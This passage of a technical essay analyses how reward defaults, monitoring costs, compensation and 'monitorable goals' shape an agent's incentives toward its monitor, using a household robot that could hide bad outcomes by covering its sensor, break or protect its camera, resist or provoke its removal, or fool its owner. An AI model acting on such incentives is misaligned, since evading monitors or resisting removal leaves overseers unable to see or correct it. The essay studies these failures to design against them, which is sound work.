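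Genuine outages matter more than one might expect. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* notes that unravelling fails if the sender may lack evidence and can't prove that it lacks it. The paper's example is a hedge fund that can hide poor early returns by pretending its trading record is shorter than it is.

For the robot, suppose reports are free but a share q of them fail at random. The missing outcomes are now a mixture of outages, which average 0.5, and withheld outcomes, which average d/2. Setting d to the mean of this mixture gives

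d = √q / (1 + √q)

When innocent faults block 1% of reports (q = 1%), the default settles at 0.09, and the agent withholds the worst 9% of its outcomes. The agent is then responsible for about nine in ten missing reports. With q = 20%, it withholds the worst 31%. Even rare faults can therefore let the agent hide many bad outcomes. This withholding also lowers the credit for innocent outages, which at q = 1% receive 0.09 although their outcomes average 0.5.

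### Not sceptical enough

The fifth premise is that the receiver values silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game where one person had private information and could disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

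Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld. Senders who expected this could benefit by staying silent.

We can extend the earlier calculation to see how much scepticism matters. Suppose the receiver starts from the average of all outcomes, 0.5, and moves only a fraction s of the way towards the true mean of the withheld ones. With free reports and no outages, the value of silence settles at (1 − s)/(2 − s):

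| Scepticism, s | Value of silence | True mean of withheld outcomes | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A default that training never updates corresponds to the first row. A default that averages recent gaps with older ones the agent didn't cause behaves like the rows in between, at least until the older data no longer affect the average.

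The mean of the missing rewards can't be calculated from a log that lacks them. To estimate it, the robot's owner would have to pick some of the gaps in the log at random and check them later, perhaps by inspecting the kitchen in the evening. If the owner checks only the gaps that look suspicious, the estimate will probably be too low.

### Defaults fitted to past behaviour

It is important to re-estimate the default because a value that is right for past data can become wrong when the policy responds to it. Suppose the sensor fails at random on 5% of steps in the first month, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the robot hasn't learned to cover the sensor. The missing rewards average 0.5, so a designer who checks every one of them would correctly choose d = 0.5.

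With that default, the robot gains by covering the sensor whenever an outcome is worth less than 0.5. Once training has reinforced this, reports are missing on 52.5% of steps and the missing rewards average 0.27, so the default is 0.23 too high. The designer checked the default correctly, but on gaps produced by the robot's earlier policy, before it learned to cover the sensor.

Statisticians have disagreed over a similar point. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that writers use the term in two senses. The weaker sense concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred, and the stronger one covers every pattern that could have occurred. They describe an exchange about a dataset with no missing values, in which a value's chance of going missing depended on the value itself. Heitjan called the data missing at random, and Diggle disagreed.

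The weaker sense can be enough for analysing a finished dataset. But a designer choosing a default needs to know about gaps that haven't occurred yet, because training will change which gaps occur. A month without missing reports doesn't show that the sensor would survive a crash, or that the robot would leave it uncovered afterwards.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies decisions about people who can withhold data, such as applicants who leave out a bad test score. Which data are missing depends on the classifier, because the classifier creates the incentive to withhold. If it fills in the average for a missing score, applicants with below-average scores gain by leaving theirs out, even if every earlier gap was a clerical error.

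The paper proposes accounting for that response when choosing the rule. It develops classifiers that give people no reason to withhold information, including a modified version of logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes), and reports good results on real datasets. The corresponding way to test a default for the robot is to train a policy with it, let the policy find ways to lose reports, and then check a random sample of the new gaps.

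## When the agent is indifferent to its monitor

A well-chosen default value can make the agent indifferent to its monitor, but under weaker forms of indifference, training can still favour hiding an accident.

### Three strengths of indifference

When the agent is fully indifferent to its monitor, the monitor incentive is zero for every state and action. The agent gets the same credit for whatever it does, including mistakes, whether the monitor is on or off.

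Average indifference only requires the monitor incentives to sum to zero when each action is weighted by how often the current policy takes it. Suppose monitoring is free and the household robot earns 1 on 80% of its steps, 0 on 10% and −10 on 10%, for an average of −0.2. With the default d also set to −0.2, the monitor incentives are 1.2, 0.2 and −9.8, and their weighted average is zero. The robot is then indifferent if it must set its monitor once, before it knows which steps will go badly. If it can choose at each step, it gains 9.8 by hiding an accident. The average incentive also changes as the robot improves. If d stays fixed while accidents fall to 2% of steps and rewards of 1 rise to 88%, the average incentive becomes 0.88, and training favours guarding the monitor.

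Eventual indifference means that the incentive shrinks to zero as learning goes on. A reward model that only fills in missing rewards produces this result once its estimates are accurate, but an early error, like the one from a lucky first trip with the plates, can stop the reports that would correct it. So the trained agent is indifferent in this sense only if something, such as forced exploration, keeps the reports coming during training.

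### What full indifference requires

The earlier formula for the monitor incentive assumed that the monitor changes nothing except the report and the monitor reward. Without that assumption, it has a third term:

monitor incentive = (E[rᵉ] − d) + (rᵐ with monitor on − rᵐ with monitor off) + γ(V_on − V_off)

V_on and V_off are the average values of the next state after taking the same environment action with the monitor on and off. All three terms are zero, and the agent has no other use for its monitor, if five conditions hold:

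1. The default equals the expected environment reward for that state and action.
2. The default doesn't depend on the monitor's state.
3. The monitor reward is zero.
4. The monitor doesn't affect the task.
5. The agent has nothing left to learn from the monitor.

Under the first four conditions, the agent is indifferent to its monitor over whole plans as well as single steps. At the last step of an episode, there is no later value to count, so the credit is the same with the monitor on or off. Reaching that step is therefore worth the same either way, which makes the agent indifferent at the step before it too, and so on back to the start.

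If the default differs from the expected reward, the agent gains by hiding the steps where the default is higher. The exception is when a reward model provides the reward at both monitored and unmonitored steps, because its errors are then the same whether or not a step is monitored, and they cancel.

A default that depends on the monitor's state can fail even when the reward model has plenty of data. If the reward table has separate entries for "spill, owner home" and "spill, owner out", no report will ever reach the second, which keeps its starting value, say 0, while the first settles at −10. Parisi and colleagues note that a design which merges the environment's state with the monitor's can apply what it learns with the owner home to when the owner is out only if its designers build in the right generalisation. A neural network might separate the two cases without anyone intending it,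 for example if its input is a camera image that shows whether the owner is there.

A non-zero monitor reward tips every choice that is otherwise balanced, so any cost favours switching the monitor off.

The condition that monitoring doesn't affect the task fails whenever someone acts on what the monitor shows. In the example from Kazemipour and colleagues, the supervisor who left the room didn't affect the task, but a supervisor may also step in. Suppose a robot's reward function scores a job at 5, and a watching owner dislikes how the robot does it and stops it 40% of the time, leaving it with 0. The job is then worth 3 on average with the owner watching and 5 without, so the monitor incentive is −2 even if the default for missing rewards is perfect. The only default d that removes this incentive is one that is wrong by exactly enough to offset it.

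The formula does not cover the last condition, because credited return leaves out the value of information. For example, suppose a robot with ten tasks left has one method worth 0.5 per task and an untried one that is equally likely to be worth 1 on every task or 0 on every task. With no reports, it expects 5 in total whichever it picks. If it tries the new method once under monitoring, it expects 0.5 from that task and 0.75 from each of the other nine, because it can keep the better method. The total is 7.25, so an agent that plans for what it will learn would give up as much as 2.25 in reward for that one report. Further reports have no value to it because it already knows which method is better.

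### The five defaults side by side

The table compares three actions, worth 1, 0 and −10, when monitoring is free and when it subtracts 0.2 from the credit. Each entry gives the monitor setting with the higher credit. The penalty for a missing reward is −11, slightly below the −10.2 credited for the worst action when it is monitored. When missing rewards are dropped, the baseline is fixed at 0.5.

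| Default | Free: 1 | Free: 0 | Free: −10 | Cost 0.2: 1 | Cost 0.2: 0 | Cost 0.2: −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 0 | on | either | off | on | off | off |
| Dropping | on | off | off | on | off | off |
| Penalty of −11 | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| Accurate reward model | either | either | either | off | off | off |
| Bound of −10, no report yet | on | on | either | on | on | off |
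| Bound of −10, after reports | either | either | either | off | off | off |

The agent is indifferent to monitoring for all three actions only when monitoring is free and the default is either the reward model or the bound after reports. At a monitoring cost of 0.2, both defaults give the agent an incentive to switch monitoring off, even for the harmless actions. Only the penalty default gives it an incentive to keep monitoring on in every case.

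Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that a constant can do better if it replaces a whole return rather than one step's reward. If a robot's camera fails by chance for whole days at a time, and training gives each of those days the same total reward whatever the robot does, then those days add the same amount to every policy's return. The best policy is therefore the one that does best on days when the camera works, so the robot in effect acts as if the camera never failed.

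The proof holds only if the robot can't change the chance that the camera fails. The proof also doesn't show which action the robot should choose once it can tell that the camera is down, because every action that day earns the same reward.

### Maintenance and small costs

The benefit of indifference is clearest during repairs. A flat penalty gave the robot a reason to lock its owner out, but a fully indifferent robot loses nothing when the owner takes the camera down, so it has no such reason.

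But the robot also loses nothing when it breaks the camera by accident. If the camera stands on a tripod in the hallway and walking around it takes one extra step, a robot expecting a return of 30 loses 0.3 to discounting by taking the detour, so it does better by knocking the tripod over.

A fairly simple remedy for this problem is to count a broken camera as damage to the house. If breaking things earns −5, the robot walks around the tripod, and it still has no incentive to resist when the owner takes the camera down. Another sensor has to report the damage, at least while the robot is learning, or the −5 for breaking the camera will be missing too.

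Running costs are more awkward because they accumulate. In the Button grid, the optimal policy turns the monitor off on the way to the goal, and we can work out when the extra move pays. For an agent at the button with two moves left to the goal, a monitoring cost of c per step and γ = 0.99, pressing gains

0.99 × (c − 0.01)

if the press itself is charged as a monitored step. With the grid's cost of 0.2, the gain is 0.19. Any cost above 0.01 would be enough, and with more moves left the threshold is lower still.

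Parisi and colleagues call a solvable monitored MDP "invariant" if some optimal policy takes environment actions that would also be optimal for the environment reward alone. The Simple and Penalty grids are invariant. In both, the agent declines monitoring because it carries a negative reward, but it walks to the goal exactly as it would if monitoring carried none. The Button grid isn't invariant, since the agent makes an extra move just to reach the switch. Invariance may matter more to a designer than indifference, because it concerns whether the monitor changes how the agent does the task. The method with two Q-tables that picks the environment action first failed on the Button grid, but Parisi and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy in invariant problems under the same conditions as the reward model.

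The agent in the Button grid is doing nothing wrong by its own objective. It knows the rewards, they never change, and another report would reduce its reward by 0.2 and give it no new information. A household differs from the grid because the owner has uses for the reports beyond training the robot. They might reveal that the robot's behaviour has drifted, or that the new floor stains when the old one didn't. A penalty for the owner's time accounts for the burden of monitoring but not for these benefits. If the only aim is to restore indifference, the designer can leave the penalty out of the robot's reward, or subtract the same 0.2 whether the monitor is on or off.

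### Paying for uptime

A designer who wants the monitor to stay on can instead make the monitor reward positive, which the framework allows. If each monitored step carries a penalty of 0.2, adding a reward of 0.3 leaves a net reward of 0.1, so the agent does better with the monitor on whichever action it takes, provided the default is accurate.

The per-step bonus also rewards the agent for delaying. In the Simple grid, an agent one move from the goal would get 1.1 by entering at once under monitoring. If it stays out for all 50 steps of the episode, it collects about 3.95 from bonuses alone. Waiting is better than entering the goal whenever the net bonus exceeds about 0.01 per step.

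Capping the total reward an agent can collect from being monitored limits how long it delays reaching the goal. Suppose the monitor has a battery with four charges, each monitored step uses one, and the agent receives a net reward of 0.1 per charge used. An agent two moves from the goal gets 1.19 by going straight there, which leaves two charges unused. It gets 1.36 if it first wastes two steps to use up the extra charges, so it still reaches the goal, but two steps late.

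Rewarding the agent for the share of steps monitored, rather than the number, would remove most of the remaining delay, because an agent monitored throughout already gets that reward in full.

Neither change gives the agent any information about who may turn the monitor off. With γ = 0.99, a net payment of 0.1 per step forever is worth 10, the same as the loss from flooding the kitchen. The robot would therefore gain from doing anything less harmful than a flood to stop its owner from permanently removing the camera. This incentive to over-protect the camera is much weaker than under the flat penalty, where 1,030 was at stake, but it remains. A smaller payment would weaken it further and also make the robot more willing to switch the monitor off itself when something else is at stake.

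### Compensating the agent

The compensation approach separates the two cases by replacing the reward the agent loses when its owner turns the monitor off. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a general version for an agent whose reward function changes partway through its work.

One example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It judges age correctly two times in three. People check 1% of its decisions, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake they find. A robot that gives wristbands only to people who look old enough averages 0.497 per person. A robot that gives one to everybody averages 0.99, because the reward from the extra drinks is much larger than the occasional penalty. The wristband works like a monitor's switch, because the robot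 controls a signal that determines which rewards it can get later.

The remedy is a one-off "corrective reward" at the moment the robot moves from the door to the bar:

correction = V(old reward) − V(new reward)

The first term is the best return the robot could still have expected under the old reward function. The second is the return it expects under the new one, given its own policy. The correction cancels whatever the robot stood to gain at the bar, so only the penalties at the door distinguish its options. Those penalties average 1/300 per person if the robot judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everybody a wristband, so judging by looks is better. Once at the bar, the robot has already received the correction and can gain only by serving drinks properly. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one after it.

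In the camera example, the old reward includes a term for uptime and the new one doesn't. If the owner removes the camera for good, the correction is 10. Giving the robot a reward of 0.1 per step during any outage the owner has approved has the same effect. The robot then loses 10 if it breaks the camera itself but nothing if it lets the owner remove it. The reward during approved outages has to be the net 0.1 because, with the full 0.3, the robot would gain by persuading its owner to approve outages. The training procedure also has to identify who caused the outage, the same attribution problem that arises with penalties.

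An error in the correction gives the robot an incentive either to get the camera removed or to prevent its removal. If the true loss is 10 and the correction is 12, the robot gains 2 by provoking the owner into removing the camera. If the correction is 8, it gains up to 2 by resisting. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how the world works. They stress that when its beliefs are wrong, the designer should calculate the correction from those beliefs rather than from the truth.

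The more serious objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the arrangement. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that the correction isn't stable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which would make the correction more stable and probably leave the behaviour unchanged.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a related problem about off-switches. In the simple version of compensation it examines, an agent that reaches the switch gets the same return whether or not someone presses it, but the agent may still have an incentive to avoid the switch altogether. In one example, the agent allows itself to be shut down only because going around the switch would give it a slightly lower return. The paper also finds that this version of compensation doesn't lead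 an agent to preserve the off-switch in other agents it creates. As with monitoring costs, the agent's behavior depends on small incentives once the large ones cancel.

### Monitorable goals

A more recent proposal changes how training scores every action, rather than adding a reward when the monitor goes off. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal "monitorable" if an agent pursuing it doesn't behave differently because a monitor is present. Such an agent has no reason to work against the monitor, though it need not help the monitor understand what it sees.

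The method gives the agent a free way to override the monitor, such as cancelling an alarm before it reaches a person. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to use the override. Training then credits the action with

Q(action, with override) + δ if the agent accepts monitoring

Here Q is the return the action would bring under the original goal if the agent overrode the monitor, whether or not it does so. The bonus δ is small and positive. The agent must also be myopic, meaning that it maximises only the credit for its current action. It can still plan ahead, because Q includes the later rewards of the original task.

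In the earlier example, a watching owner stopped a job worth 5 in 40% of cases. Let the robot also be able to fool the owner, at a cost of 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the credits are:

| What the robot does | Original goal | Monitorable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job, overrides the monitor | 5 | 5 |
| Does the job, accepts monitoring | 3 | 5.01 |
| Fools the owner, overrides the monitor | 4.5 | 4.5 |
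| Fools the owner, accepts monitoring | 4.5 | 4.51 |

Accepting monitoring honestly goes from the worst option under the original goal to the best under the monitorable goal. Fooling the owner no longer benefits the agent, because the override would have had the same effect without the 0.5 penalty.

This extends the trick that makes a reward model indifferent. Apart from the bonus, training now credits the same estimated return, not just the same estimated reward, whether the monitor is on or off. The method can therefore handle a monitor that affects the task, which no default for a missing reward can do. The bonus doesn't slow the agent down, because an agent next to the goal gets 1 + δ for entering and only 0.99 + δ for waiting.

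Hudson considers the simpler alternative of ignoring the monitor during training. An agent trained that way might learn to accept monitors when people ignore them and trick them when people don't, since no training example would distinguish this goal from always accepting monitors. Hudson doubts that models of roughly human ability would know enough about their situation to do this. For Hudson, the main benefit of the monitorable goal is that developers can keep training on episodes in which the monitor led someone to step in.

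The main objection is that developers must sometimes let the agent override the monitor when the monitor has found something wrong. Q has to be learned from data, and monitored episodes provide that data only when nobody intervenes, so developers need some overrides to learn what an interrupted job would have earned. The household robot's owner, for example, would have to let it finish some of the jobs they want to stop. Hudson accepts that training needs some overriding but suspects that its frequency could fall to zero in the limit.

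The robot also keeps attempting the job that its owner would stop, because the method does not change its original goal. The owner can see the attempt and correct the reward function, but Hudson says it is unclear whether this would work in practice. He wants much stronger theory and evidence before recommending that anyone train on behaviour a monitor has caught. The proposal is so far a conceptual argument without experiments.
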